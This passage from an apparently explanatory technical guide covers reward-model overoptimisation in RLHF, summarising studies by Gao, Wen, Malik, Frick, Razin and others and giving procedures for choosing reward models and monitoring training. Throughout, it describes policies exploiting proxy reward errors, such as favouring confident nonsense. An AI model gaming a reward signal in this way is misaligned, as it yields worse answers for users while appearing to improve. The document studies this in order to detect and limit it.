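| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.36 | 0.90 |
| 147 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

The curve is nearly flat around its peak. Best-of-16 achieves 90 per cent of the greatest possible gain with about a ninth of the samples needed to reach the peak. A developer who is unsure where the peak lies therefore loses little by stopping early.

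Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula when they had data only up to N = 1,000, or about 6 nats. They then extended the experiment to N = 60,000, and the formula predicted the new results well. This is better evidence for the formula than a close fit to data they had already seen.

The peak for reinforcement learning is harder to predict. It lies at d = e^(a/b − 1), so a small error in b has a large effect. If a = 1, lowering b from 0.5 to 0.4 moves the peak from 7.4 nats to 20. The same proportional change in the best-of-N example, from 0.25 to 0.20, moves the peak only from 4 nats to 6.25. A peak predicted by fitting the reinforcement learning curve to the early part of a run is therefore unreliable.

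Because KL divergence is a poor scale for comparing best-of-N sampling with reinforcement learning, Gao and colleagues also compared them by proxy score. The relation between proxy and gold scores was similar for both methods, although reinforcement learning reached a higher peak gold score. Stiennon and colleagues had earlier found that human raters judged best-of-N and reinforcement learning policies about equally good when their average reward-model scores were equal.

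### What changed the curves

Larger proxies gave higher gold scores, and b fell smoothly as their size increased. More training data also helped, but only beyond about 2,000 comparisons. With fewer, proxies of every size did little better than guessing, which gives a loss of 0.693. Repeating the same data made little difference. Training on 2,000 comparisons reduced the loss to 0.686, and going through them four times reduced it only to 0.684, whereas training on 8,000 different comparisons reduced it to 0.655.

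Gao and colleagues compared policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters. The larger policy gained less because it started from a higher level, but both peaked at almost the same KL divergence, so the larger one did not exploit the proxy sooner. This may not hold for much larger policies, since they tested only two sizes.

The KL penalty had the same effect as stopping training early. It limited how far the policy diverged from its starting point, but the gold score at any given divergence was the same with or without the penalty. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

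Collecting new comparisons during training should also help. If a and b stay constant, splitting a run of total distance d into k equal rounds, with a new reward model for each, adds b × d × ln k to the final gold score. By this formula, using two rounds instead of one adds 0.69 × b × d, a third round adds a further 0.41 × b × d, and a fourth adds 0.29 × b × d.

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested repeated rounds of RLHF with a 7-billion-parameter gold model, a 410-million-parameter policy and proxy reward models of 70 and 160 million parameters. The proxies became more robust with each round, especially when the researchers trained them on comparisons from all rounds so far. But the gains shrank after three rounds for most versions of the method, and every version still showed some overoptimisation after the fourth.

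### Whether equal test loss means equal robustness

Gao and colleagues also tested their suspicion that two reward models with the same loss on held-out comparisons would withstand optimisation equally well, whether they reached that loss through more parameters or more data. If so, a developer could predict from that loss how well a reward model would withstand optimisation, without optimising against it.

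They compared their proxies' held-out loss with the gold scores from best-of-1,000, and described the result as weak evidence for the idea. The comparison covers only one amount of optimisation. All the proxies also had the same architecture and learned from the same gold model's labels on the same kind of answers, so they probably made similar errors. Reward models from different developers can make quite different errors, as RM-Bench showed with two models that had nearly the same average accuracy but opposite preferences about style. The result also concerns loss, which depends on the size of the score gaps as well as their direction, so it may not apply to accuracy.

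### How much optimisation the data can support

Gao and colleagues found no simple rule for how the curves depend on the amount of training data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. If a developer has M comparisons and allows a divergence of K nats, the achievable gain grows roughly as

√min(ln M, K).

Their argument treats the true rewards of all possible answers as independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers and provide no information about any others. If only a fraction p of all answers suit a given prompt, the developer can at best choose the best of about 2pM answers, which by the earlier bound for normal draws gains at most about σ√(2 ln(2pM)). Separately, a policy that moves K nats from its starting point can gain at most σ√(2K). Combining the two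 limits gives

gain ≤ σ√(2 × min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)}).

Aouad and colleagues also describe a procedure that comes close to this limit. The developer takes √(2M) answers and compares every pair to get their complete order. This gives fewer answers to choose from than the upper limit is based on, but because of the logarithm and the square root, the two results differ only by a factor of about √2 when M is large.

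The divergence budget should therefore grow in step with ln(pM). A smaller budget leaves some of the information in the comparisons unused, and a larger one lets the policy start to exploit the proxy's errors. Ten times as much data raises the budget by ln 10, or about 2.3 nats, which for best-of-N means about ten times as many samples. If quality peaked at 4 nats (best-of-147) with the original data, it would now peak at about 6.3 nats (best-of-1,480). If the pairwise procedure is a better guide than the upper limit, the budget grows by only half as much, to about 5.2 nats (best-of-470). Since nobody knows p, the rule gives the change in a budget but not its initial value.

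To test the law, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. They trained the proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons and tested each on 128 new prompts, with 8,192 responses per prompt. For each proxy, they recorded the highest average gold score across all values of N. For the smallest proxy, a straight line in √ln M explained 99.2 per cent of the variation in these peak scores, compared with 80.3 per cent for a line in √M and 57.1 per cent for a line in M.

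A line in ln M, without the square root, explained 99.0 per cent, a fit statistically indistinguishable from that of the proposed law. When the researchers added noise to the labels, ln M fitted slightly better for this proxy. The square root fitted significantly better for the two larger proxies trained on noise-free labels. The experiment clearly shows that returns to data diminish quickly, but it gives less support to the exact formula.

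Every training prompt in the experiment had 300 comparisons, so larger datasets also covered more prompts, from two in the smallest to 1,000 in the largest. A developer who collects ten times more comparisons on the same prompts may therefore gain less than the law predicts. The fits also concern the height of the peak, not the divergence at which it occurs, so they don't directly test the rule of 2.3 nats.

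In the theory, the proxy is the best possible estimate of the true reward given the comparisons, so exceeding the budget wastes effort but doesn't lower quality. Real reward models are worse estimates, so exceeding the budget can lower quality.

### The same pattern without a reward model

Some training methods don't use a separate reward model. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), the best known, trains the policy directly on the comparisons. It raises the probability of each chosen answer relative to the rejected one, measuring both against the starting policy.

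Overoptimisation still occurs with direct alignment algorithms such as DPO. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) used DPO and two similar methods, at seven penalty strengths, to train policies with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts. GPT-4 compared the policies' summaries with those in the dataset. As KL divergence increased, win rates generally rose and then fell. The clearest exception was the largest policy trained with IPO, one of the other two methods, which showed little or no decline. Policies with weak penalties often did best after a quarter of the first pass through the data.

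Gao and colleagues' reinforcement learning formula fitted these win rates with half the error of a quadratic curve in KL divergence. But a quadratic in d, the shape of their best-of-N formula, fitted about as well. Direct training therefore produces the same rise and fall, but we can't tell from these results which formula describes it.

### Running a simulation

A company that wants to estimate how far it can optimise its own reward model could proceed as follows:

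1. Choose a gold model that is much larger than the proxies, from a different model family and trained on different data. Check its accuracy on the company's own human votes.
2. Sample pairs of answers from the starting policy, using prompts from the product, and let the gold model label them.
3. Train proxies on these labels with the same method and number of comparisons as the real reward model. Train others on a third and a tenth of the data to see how the peak moves.
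4. For about 100 new prompts, sample several thousand responses each and score them all with both the proxy and the gold model.
5. Calculate the average gold score for each N, plot it against d, and find the peak. Repeat the calculation on random resamples of the prompts to see how much the peak moves.
6. If the real policy will use reinforcement learning, also train a policy against the proxy, save it at regular intervals, and record its KL divergence and gold score each time. Repeat the run with different random seeds. Wolf and colleagues used eight for most of their methods.

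The fifth step doesn't require new samples for every N. Sort the S responses to a prompt from the lowest proxy score to the highest. If someone draws N of them at random, the response in position i is the highest-scoring one with probability

C(i − 1, N − 1) / C(S, N),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. Weighting the gold scores by these probabilities gives the expected result of best-of-N. Both Gao and colleagues and Aouad and colleagues used this kind of estimate. It becomes unreliable as N approaches S, because nearly all the weight falls on a few responses, so the company should sample several times more responses than the largest N it plans to use.

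The labels in the second step should include some human inconsistency. One way to add it is to turn the gold model's score gaps into probabilities with the Bradley-Terry formula and draw each label at random using those probabilities. The company can scale the scores until two independent draws agree as often as two of its raters do. Most of the disagreement will then be on close pairs, where real raters are also likely to disagree. Aouad and colleagues drew labels this way without scaling the scores, and 33.6 per cent of the labels went against the gold model's preference. Two such draws would agree between 55 and 66 per cent of the time, less often than InstructGPT's raters, who agreed on about 73 per cent of pairs.

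### Where simulation can mislead

The gold model also makes mistakes. One of Gao and colleagues' prompts is the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With 10 samples, the proxy chose "A sponge", which the gold model scored 0.48. With 30,000 samples, it chose a description of how potholes damage vehicles, which the gold model scored 0.55. The simulation counts this as an improvement, although the second answer is worse.

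A more serious problem is that the proxy learns from the gold model's labels and can pick up its mistakes. If both models overrate confident nonsense, the simulation won't show an error, and the gold score will keep rising while real quality falls. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their setup leaves out any mismatch between the labels and what people want. The company can look for such cases by rescoring the same responses with a second gold model from another developer. If that model's scores peak much earlier, people should read the responses on which the two gold models disagree.

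Simulation can also underestimate how far the real reward model can be optimised. The simulated proxies have to be much smaller than the gold model, whereas the company's real reward model may be as large as any gold model it could use. A larger reward model would probably withstand more optimisation than the proxies. Since simulation can err in either direction, the company shouldn't assume that the simulated peak is a safe limit.

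Dubois and colleagues showed how much human inconsistency matters by running the same training methods with three sources of labels: human raters, a single GPT-4 prompt, and a pool of 13 differently prompted simulated raters with 25 per cent of labels flipped at random. With human raters and with the noisy pool, win rates rose and then fell as optimisation increased. With the single GPT-4 prompt, win rates didn't fall, and best-of-1,024 appeared much better than reinforcement learning. When people judged the outputs, the reinforcement learning policy won 55 per cent of comparisons with a fixed reference model, while best-of-1,024 won 51 per cent.

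An ordinary validation of the GPT-4 labels would not have revealed this problem. They agreed with the human majority 65 per cent of the time, about as often as another person did (66 per cent). But the human labels were less consistent, with a single judgement differing from the majority of three about 35 per cent of the time, compared with 10 per cent for GPT-4. Dubois and colleagues suggest that human inconsistency makes the reward model worse, so overoptimisation starts sooner. Consistent labels don't prevent it altogether, since Gao and colleagues still saw the gold score fall with a perfectly consistent gold model.

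Consistent labels are better for training a product than the noisy labels that make a simulation realistic. In human evaluations, the policy trained on GPT-4's consistent labels won 50 per cent of comparisons. The policy trained on the noisy pool's labels won 43 per cent, slightly less than the 44 per cent won by the model it started from.

Simulation is more reliable for comparing methods than for locating a peak. Across eleven systems, the rankings by simulated and human raters had a correlation of 0.98. A company can therefore be more confident using a simulation to choose between more data and a larger reward model than using one to decide that training should stop at 6 nats.

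### Forecasting from real ratings

Real ratings can replace the gold model if the policy moves only a very short distance. Choi, Nam and Lee (2026), in *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings*, show that for small K the gain in human ratings is approximately

A√K + B × K.

This is the best-of-N formula with a = A and b = −B, but here the researchers derive it mathematically and estimate both constants before any optimisation. A is √2 times the correlation between proxy scores and human ratings, when the ratings are measured in standard deviations. With 75 per cent accuracy and normally distributed noise, the correlation is 0.71, so A is 1.0. B depends mainly on whether the answers with the highest proxy scores are as good as that correlation suggests. If they are worse, B is negative and the gain begins to level off.

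The method needs at least two human ratings for each of a few hundred answers. Choi and colleagues estimated the constants from 30 per cent of the answers in existing datasets and predicted the effect of favouring high-scoring answers among the rest. Including B reduced the prediction error by 6 to 34 per cent compared with using A alone.

However, they checked these predictions only up to 0.10 nats, and even best-of-2 usually exceeds that. They also trained a policy with DPO, using a second reward model in place of human raters. The actual gain was about half of what ideal optimisation would have achieved at the same divergence.

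A developer also cannot find the peak by extending the forecast. If A = 1 and B = −0.25, the B term reduces the predicted gain at 0.10 nats by only 8 per cent, from 0.316 to 0.291, yet its size determines where the peak falls. In Choi and colleagues' datasets, between 25 and 53 per cent of the confidence intervals for B included zero, and the formula has no peak when B is zero. A simulation can suggest where the peak might be, but confirming it requires human comparisons of policies optimised to just below and just above that point.

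## Whether a more accurate reward model gives a better policy

A developer with several candidate reward models rarely has the resources to train a policy against each one and have people judge the results, so developers usually choose the most accurate candidate. Several research groups have tested this shortcut by optimising policies against many reward models and checking whether the more accurate ones gave better policies. They report correlations between accuracy and policy quality ranging from below zero to 0.87. Much of this spread comes from differences in how the groups ran their experiments, which help show when accuracy is a good guide.

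### Reward models that differ only in label noise

Wen and colleagues trained ten reward models from the same 8-billion-parameter language model and the same comparisons, but flipped a different share of the labels for each. Each of the ten then played the gold reward model in turn, with the other nine as proxies. This gave 90 combinations of gold model and proxy for the price of ten reward models. For each combination, the researchers measured the proxy's accuracy against the gold model's judgements, and the share of the possible improvement that the proxy delivered:

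(gold score after optimising against the proxy − starting gold score) / (gold score after optimising against the gold model − starting gold score).

A value of 0.8 means that the policy made four-fifths of the improvement it would have made with the gold model itself.

The rank correlation between accuracy and this share was 0.75 for best-of-1,280 sampling and 0.61 for proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common policy gradient method, run without a KL penalty. Proxies with similar accuracy could still produce policies of quite different quality.

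A developer who picks only one reward model will care more about whether the most accurate proxy gave the best policy. The researchers ranked that proxy's policy among the others and averaged the reciprocal of its rank. This average would be 1 if the policy always came first and 0.5 if it always came second. It was 0.63 for best-of-N and 0.52 for PPO. Picking one of the nine proxies at random would give 0.31 on average, so accuracy was a useful guide, but the most accurate proxy often did not give the best policy.

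These conditions favour accuracy because the same gold model decided which answers were right and which policies were good, and because randomly flipped labels probably produce errors close to random noise, the mildest kind. When the researchers instead trained reward models on different amounts of data, the correlation for best-of-N was much lower than for reward models built on different language models. They suggest that the models trained on different amounts of data were too similar to tell apart.

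### Best-of-N and reinforcement learning give different answers

Malik and colleagues report the highest correlation. They had 113 reward models each choose the best of 16 responses to questions from seven standard tests of mathematics, programming, knowledge and instruction following. The correlation between a reward model's RewardBench 2 score and the average score of the responses it chose was 0.87. Of the benchmark's six domains, Factuality best predicted that average score.

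The responses came from Tulu 3 8B SFT, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. The researchers chose it because it was fairly weak. Stronger models answered so many questions correctly that it mattered less which of their 16 responses was chosen, and results on the seven tests no longer rose and fell together. The correlation of 0.87 is therefore less informative for a developer with a strong policy.

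The researchers then used 17 of their own reward models to train the same language model with PPO. Its average score on nine tests was 54.1 before training. Five of the 17 illustrate the pattern:

| Reward model | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 result | Result after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest of the 17 | 6.1 | 20.8 | 38.0 |
| Same origin as the policy, modest benchmark score | 49.8 | 48.0 | 60.2 |
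| Same origin as the policy, high benchmark score | 68.7 | 52.4 | 59.8 |
| Same origin, but trained on comparisons with other prompts | 65.6 | 49.2 | 58.5 |
| Different origin, highest benchmark score | 72.9 | 56.4 | 54.5 |

The last two columns average different sets of tests, so they are comparable only within a column.

Under PPO, unlike under best-of-16, policy scores levelled off as reward model accuracy rose. Nine reward models that matched the policy in both origin and training prompts scored from 49.8 to 68.7 on RewardBench 2, yet the policies trained with them all scored between 59.5 and 60.7. Part of this similarity may arise because Malik and colleagues reported the best checkpoint from several training settings for each reward model, which hides any decline later in training.

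Second, three of the 17 reward models started from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct instead of a Tulu model, and they did badly in PPO. They had the three highest best-of-16 results, but the policies trained with them reached only 54.5 to 56.4. A weaker KL penalty did not close the gap. Malik and colleagues do not establish why such a small difference in origin mattered so much, given that the Llama and Tulu models share the same base model and differ only in later training. The finding also rests on only three reward models and one policy. Even so, it is a serious reason not to assume that the top reward model on a leaderboard will work well in PPO.

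The published scores also show how much a correlation depends on which reward models it includes:

| Reward models included | Correlation with best-of-16 result | Correlation with PPO result |
|---|---|---|
| All 17 | 0.92 | 0.72 |
| All except the three weakest | 0.66 | −0.72 |
| Only the nine that matched the policy and were not weak | 0.72 | −0.26 |

For PPO, removing three reward models that nobody would use turns a strong positive correlation between RewardBench 2 score and policy performance into an equally strong negative one. The negative correlation comes mostly from the reward models of different origin. Among the nine matched models, the correlation is −0.26, which is indistinguishable from zero because their policies differ by barely a point. RewardBench 2 scores were useful for ruling out reward models that would ruin a policy, but not for choosing among the decent ones.

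### Policies that the public rated

Both of these projects measured success automatically, whereas Frick and colleagues asked people. They took nine popular reward models with high scores on the original RewardBench, and had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct write 16 answers to each of 8,000 prompts. For every prompt, the answer each reward model scored highest became the chosen answer, and another answer, at a randomly drawn rank, became the rejected one. The researchers then used DPO to train one policy on each reward model's pairs. Visitors to Chatbot Arena compared these policies and three unmodified models without knowing which was which, casting 12,190 votes over six days in September 2024.

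The best policy scored 1,216 on the Arena's rating scale, and the starting policy scored 1,178. On the usual Arena scale, that gap means people would prefer the better policy about 55 per cent of the time. Four of the nine policies scored slightly below the starting policy, though within the margin of error of about 10 points. Larger reward models did not consistently give better policies. The policy from the largest reward model, with 340 billion parameters, came last, and the policy from InternLM2's 7-billion-parameter reward model scored 31 points higher than the one from its 20-billion-parameter model.

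Frick and colleagues then looked for the measurement that would best have predicted these ratings:

- Pairwise accuracy on individual human votes predicted them best. The correlation reached 0.77, and 0.80 when the researchers judged each reward model mainly by its weakest categories of prompt.
- Accuracy at telling correct answers from incorrect ones predicted them less well. Mathematics was the most useful single subject.
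- How well a reward model ranked 20 language models overall had almost no relation to the ratings. A reward model can average out its mistakes and rank the language models correctly, but training uses its verdicts on single answers.
- RewardBench scores had a negative correlation with the ratings.

The result for weak categories makes sense if, as the researchers suggest, a policy can exploit a reward model wherever that model is weak. But they tested only nine reward models, so the 95 per cent confidence interval for a correlation of 0.77 runs from about 0.2 to 0.95. They also compared dozens of measurements, so the highest correlation is probably partly due to luck. Removing a single reward model can change a correlation considerably. The published average accuracies on correctness have a correlation of about 0.6 with the Arena scores, but this falls to about 0.3 without Athene-RM-70B,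 the most successful reward model. Several of the researchers had also helped to build the two Athene models that came first and second.

The experiment also favored accuracy on human votes as a predictor, because the votes in the test set, the prompts for most of the training and the final ratings all came from Chatbot Arena. When the researchers adjusted the ratings for style, such as length and formatting, accuracy on human votes predicted them slightly less well, while accuracy on correctness predicted them as well as before. Developers can get the same advantage by testing reward models on votes from their own product's users.

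### Why an accurate reward model can teach slowly

Accuracy doesn't depend on the size of score gaps, but policy gradient training does. Suppose a policy writes two answers to a prompt equally often. One reward model scores the better answer 1 and the worse one 0, and another scores them 0.51 and 0.49. Both rank the pair correctly. If each answer has its own logit, as in the simple model of policy gradient used earlier, the difference between the two logits grows at a rate proportional to the score gap. Training with the second reward model therefore takes 50 times as long to produce the same change.

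Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, describe this with reward variance, which is the average squared distance between the scores of the policy's answers to a prompt and their mean. It is 0.25 for the first reward model above and 0.0001 for the second. They proved that the time a policy needs to improve by a given amount is at least proportional to

(average reward variance)^(−1/3).

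A thousandfold drop in variance makes this minimum time ten times as long, however accurate the reward model is. The actual time can be longer than the minimum. In the two-answer example, the variance falls by a factor of 2,500, which makes the minimum about 14 times as long, but the actual time becomes 50 times as long.

Multiplying every score by 50 would fix the problem in the example, so Razin and colleagues put all reward models on a common scale before comparing them. But a single multiplier can't help if a reward model separates the policy's answers well on some prompts and hardly at all on others.

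An experiment to test the theory used the reward model ArmoRM as the ground truth and trained a 2.8-billion-parameter policy. Five proxy reward models were trained on ArmoRM's labels for different mixtures of answers, some from the policy and the rest from other models. A sixth was ArmoRM with its scores compressed into a narrower range but kept in the same order, so its accuracy was perfect.

| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Accuracy on other models' answers |
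|---|---|---|---|
| Trained only on the policy's answers | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Trained half on each | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Trained only on other models' answers | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| ArmoRM | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |
| ArmoRM, squeezed | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

After one pass through the training prompts, the improvement in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's answers. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, at 0.94. The policy improved much more slowly when trained with the squeezed version of ArmoRM than with less accurate reward models. Even training with ArmoRM, which supplied the true reward in this experiment, was slower at first than training with a proxy. With longer training, the true reward levelled off sooner under the proxies and could fall.

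The negative correlation with accuracy comes from the squeezed reward model, which the researchers built to demonstrate their argument. Among the five ordinary proxies, ranking by accuracy on the policy's own answers gave the same order as ranking by reward variance, so a developer choosing among them would have done well with either measure. Accuracy on other models' answers would have misled the developer, because the proxy with the lowest figure, 63.0 per cent, had the highest reward variance.

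Reward variance also depends on the policy, because a reward model may separate one policy's answers clearly but give another policy's answers nearly equal scores. Razin and colleagues proved that, as a result, one reward model can be much more effective than another for training some starting policies and much less effective for others. They then trained several policies against four public reward models, with RewardBench scores from 65.4 to 90.9, and found that the best reward model varied by policy.

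High variance is not enough either. It makes training faster, but accuracy helps determine whether training improves the policy. RM-Gemma-2B had the lowest RewardBench score of the reward models and the highest variance for every policy. The policies trained with it raised their proxy reward the most, but their true reward did not rise to match because the reward model was inaccurate.

None of this applies to best-of-N, where a reward model that ranks all answers correctly is always the best possible choice, however close together its scores are.

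### Counting only the errors that training would notice

Shang and colleagues found that many reward-model errors barely affect policy gradient training, and they used this finding to build a better accuracy measure. Their harm-aware accuracy counts an item as correct if the preferred answer scores highest or if every rejected answer scores below the policy's average for that prompt.

Suppose a reward model mistakenly scores the rejected answer higher (0.5) than the preferred one (0.3). If the policy's own answers average 0.8, neither answer is likely to become more common, so the mistake doesn't lower harm-aware accuracy. If they average 0.4, training would favour the rejected answer, so the mistake does lower it. The developer has to sample answers from the policy to estimate the average, but can reuse those samples for every candidate reward model.

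The researchers trained four language models, with 1 to 3 billion parameters, against each of 13 reward models. They chose the 13 for their wide range of RewardBench 2 scores, repeated each run three times and again treated ArmoRM's scores as the true reward. Harm-aware accuracy usually predicted the improvement in true reward better than ordinary accuracy did. Choosing the reward model with the highest harm-aware accuracy, rather than the highest ordinary accuracy, also usually gave an improvement closer to that from the best of the 13. The results were similar with another set of prompts, with another reward model as the truth, and when a GPT model judged the policies. Refining harm-aware accuracy by giving less weight to answers the policy was unlikely to write did not consistently help.

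Even so, the correlations in the main experiment stayed below 0.4, and some were negative. With 13 reward models, the 95 per cent confidence interval for a correlation of 0.4 runs from about −0.2 to 0.8, so any single correlation is weak evidence. But the correlations were weak for all four policies, under conditions that should have favoured a strong one. The experiment measured accuracy on the training prompts themselves, using labels from the same reward model that judged the policies. Accuracy on RewardBench 2 predicted the results markedly less well.

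Harm-aware accuracy can also fail to penalize a reward model for giving an excellent answer a very low score, provided the rejected answers score low too. A policy trained on such scores may never learn to write the excellent answer. The measure can also miss too many ranking mistakes when the test answers come from models much weaker than the policy, because most of those answers will score below the policy's average, and most mistakes among them will not count. It is safest to use on answers from the policy itself or from models of similar strength.

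### Which test comparisons predict best

How a developer builds the test set also affects how well accuracy predicts the policy's results, and the clearest evidence concerns the choice of prompts. In Wen and colleagues' experiment, accuracy on mathematics had a correlation of 0.61 with best-of-N results on mathematics, while accuracy on chat, code or safety had correlations of only 0.24 to 0.34 with those results. For PPO, accuracy on mathematics did not predict even the results on mathematics (a correlation of 0.15). The researchers suggest that different kinds of prompt influence one another during PPO, since all of them change the same policy.

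Going from two to five responses per prompt raised the rank correlation slightly, from 0.64 to 0.66 for best-of-N and from 0.64 to 0.67 for PPO. For a fixed total number of responses, having more responses per prompt was generally better than having more prompts. But ranking five responses takes more comparisons than ranking two. When Wen and colleagues fixed the number of comparisons and added noise to the labels, the benefit for best-of-N faded quickly as the number of responses grew, and PPO showed no clear benefit.

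Which answers a test should compare depends on how hard the developer will optimise against the reward model. Accuracy on pairs of a middling and a poor answer best predicted the results of best-of-N, while accuracy on pairs of a very good and a middling answer best predicted the results of PPO. PPO moved the policy further, so the reward model's ability to tell good answers from the best ones mattered more.

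Calibration error was only weakly correlated with policy quality, at 0.17 for best-of-N and 0.06 for PPO. The best-of-N result is unsurprising, since best-of-N depends only on the order of the scores.

The studies disagree about which model's answers to use. Razin and colleagues found that accuracy on other models' answers could be badly misleading. Wen and colleagues found no consistent advantage in taking all the answers from the policy's starting model. For best-of-N, the correlation was 0.64 using the starting model's answers and 0.70 using those of an older model, Vicuna. For PPO, the starting model's answers gave the highest correlation, 0.65, but only by a small margin.

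The two results are compatible because the reward models differed in different ways. Flipping labels at random makes a reward model worse at judging every writer's answers, so the damage will show up on almost any set of answers. Razin and colleagues' proxies had learned from different writers, so each judged some answers well and others poorly. Candidate reward models from different developers also learned from different writers, so it is safer to test them on the policy's own answers.

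Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization*, looked for test designs that predict the degree of overoptimisation a reward model will produce. They recommend pairs that differ in correctness and as little else as possible, several comparisons across a wide range of good and bad answers, and answers from a variety of models. These can include the policy's own answers, since a policy in training will start to write things that its starting version did not. They also found that a test whose results matched the degree of overoptimisation extremely closely predicted some other results less well. Resistance to overoptimisation is useful evidence about a reward model but a poor sole target, because a reward model can be hard to exploit and still do little to improve the policy.

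### Why the correlations differ so much

| Experiment | Reward models | Optimisation | What counted as success | Correlation with accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malik and colleagues | 113, very bad to very good | Best-of-16 | Scores on standard tests | 0.87 |
| Wen and colleagues | 10, with different label noise | Best-of-1,280 | Another of the ten | 0.75 |
| Wen and colleagues | The same 10 | PPO | Another of the ten | 0.61 |
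| Frick and colleagues | 9, all popular | DPO | Public votes | Up to 0.80 |
| Razin and colleagues | 6, one of them squeezed | Policy gradient | ArmoRM | −0.28 |
| Shang and colleagues | 13, a wide range | Policy gradient | ArmoRM | Below 0.4, some negative |

The range of reward models matters most for anyone reading these figures. If accuracy and policy quality are related by a straight line with the same scatter everywhere, and their correlation over a wide range is r, then among reward models whose accuracies are only k times as spread out it is

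k × r / sqrt(1 − r² + k² × r²).

If the correlation across the full set of reward models is 0.87, it falls to 0.51 in a shortlist a third as spread out and to 0.33 in one a fifth as spread out. A benchmark can therefore have a true correlation of 0.87 across the full set and still be of little use to a developer choosing among five good reward models. The same effect may explain part of the negative result for RewardBench in Frick and colleagues' experiment, where all nine reward models came from near the top of that benchmark.

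The method of optimisation matters too. Best-of-N, like Frick and colleagues' version of DPO, uses only the order of the scores, which is what accuracy measures. PPO and other policy gradient methods also use the size of the gaps between scores, and they can move the policy much further from the answers in the test set. A moderate KL penalty may make PPO more predictable. In a separate comparison, Wen and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.48 without a penalty and 0.67 with a penalty of 0.05. However, their main experiment, with the same reward models and no penalty, gave 0.61, so repeated runs may differ by almost as much as the apparent gain from the penalty. As the penalty grew, the most accurate proxy became less likely to give the best policy.

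The policy is a third cause. Both Malik and colleagues and Razin and colleagues found that a reward model's usefulness depends on the policy it trains, and every correlation for reinforcement learning was measured with particular starting policies. This dependence may be why Shang and colleagues found weak correlations even with a wide range of reward models, though their experiment doesn't isolate the cause.

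Finally, each group used its own stand-in for true reward. A reward model that shares biases with that stand-in will look better for training policies than it is. For example, the original Skywork data contains many ArmoRM labels, so a reward model trained on it has an advantage when ArmoRM serves as the true reward. Public votes avoid this problem, but they measure only what the public likes. Success can also be harder to predict when it means suiting individual users, as the weak correlations in *Personalized RewardBench* suggest.

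### A rule for choosing

Accuracy is useful for ruling out bad reward models, but it is a poor guide to which of the remaining ones is best. The company with five candidates should use accuracy to narrow the list, then compare the resulting policies' outputs to choose among the rest.

1. **Eliminate.** Measure accuracy on the private test set, including answers from the policy itself. Drop any candidate that is worse than the best by more than the margin of error, either overall or on a category of prompt that the product depends on. Treat the rest as equal.
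2. **For best-of-N, compare the selections.** Give every remaining candidate the same N responses to several hundred prompts, with N as large as it will be in the product. People or checking programs then compare the selected responses directly. This needs no training, and prompts on which two candidates select the same response need no judgement.
3. **For reinforcement learning, match the reward model to the policy.** If a strong candidate has a different origin from the policy, follow the advice of Malik and colleagues and reuse its recipe instead of the finished model. This means training a new reward model with the same data and method, but starting from the policy's own family and adding comparisons on the prompts that the policy will train on.
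4. **Check the reward variance.** Score about 16 of the policy's answers to each of a few hundred training prompts and calculate the variance within each prompt. Divide the average by the same candidate's average variance on a fixed, varied set of answers, so that its scale cancels out. Drop a candidate whose ratio is far below the others', but don't prefer one merely because its ratio is high.
5. **Train with the finalists.** Train one policy against each of the two or three remaining candidates, with the same settings and up to the KL divergence planned for the real run. Have people compare the policies with one another and with the starting policy. Detecting a true preference of 55 per cent four times in five takes about 780 comparisons per pair of policies.

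The trial runs in the last step should not be much shorter than the real one. In Razin and colleagues' experiment, the reward models that improved the policy fastest at first were not always the best for longer training, so a very short trial can favour a reward model that the policy will later exploit. A company that can afford only one run should choose the candidate that shares the policy's origin. If several do, it should choose the one with the highest accuracy on the policy's own answers.

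## Checks during and after training against the reward model

Even if the company's chosen reward model has passed its held-out tests and produced a good policy in a trial run, the real run may still fail, because it will produce answers that nobody has judged. The only direct evidence that the real run is producing a good policy comes from judging those answers as they appear.

### Checking best-of-N before training

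Best-of-N is the easiest way to get optimised answers because it needs no training. The company samples 256 answers to each of several hundred new prompts and finds the one the reward model scores highest among the first 4, first 16, first 64 and all 256. Where a program can check answers, the company plots the share of selected answers that are correct against N. For other prompts, people compare each selected answer with a random one, without knowing which is which.

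If quality peaks and then falls as N grows, the reward model is already open to overoptimisation. Frick and colleagues saw this with many reward models on MBPP Plus, a programming test. One model they tested, InternLM2-7B-Reward, scored the correct program higher in only 44 per cent of pairs. The policy trained with it still came third of nine in their public vote, so a company that checks only what users like could miss such a weakness. An average over all subjects could also hide it, so each subject needs its own curve.

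The researchers summarise each curve by its highest point and its last point, which are the same if quality never falls. The highest point of a noisy curve is partly due to chance, so the fall from it can look larger than it is. A company can avoid this by locating the peak on half of the prompts and measuring the fall on the other half.

Best-of-256 moves at most 4.5 nats from the starting policy, so checks are still needed during reinforcement learning even if the curve rises all the way to N = 256.

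### Fresh comparisons at successive checkpoints

During training, the company saves copies of the policy, called checkpoints. For each checkpoint, it takes prompts that the policy has not trained on and generates one answer from the checkpoint and one from the starting policy. Raters see the two in random order, without labels, and pick the better one. The reward model's own prediction for the same pairs is the average of

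sigmoid(score of the checkpoint's answer − score of the starting policy's answer).

Suppose the company collects 1,530 comparisons at each of five checkpoints:

| KL divergence (nats) | Win rate predicted by the reward model | Win rate according to raters |
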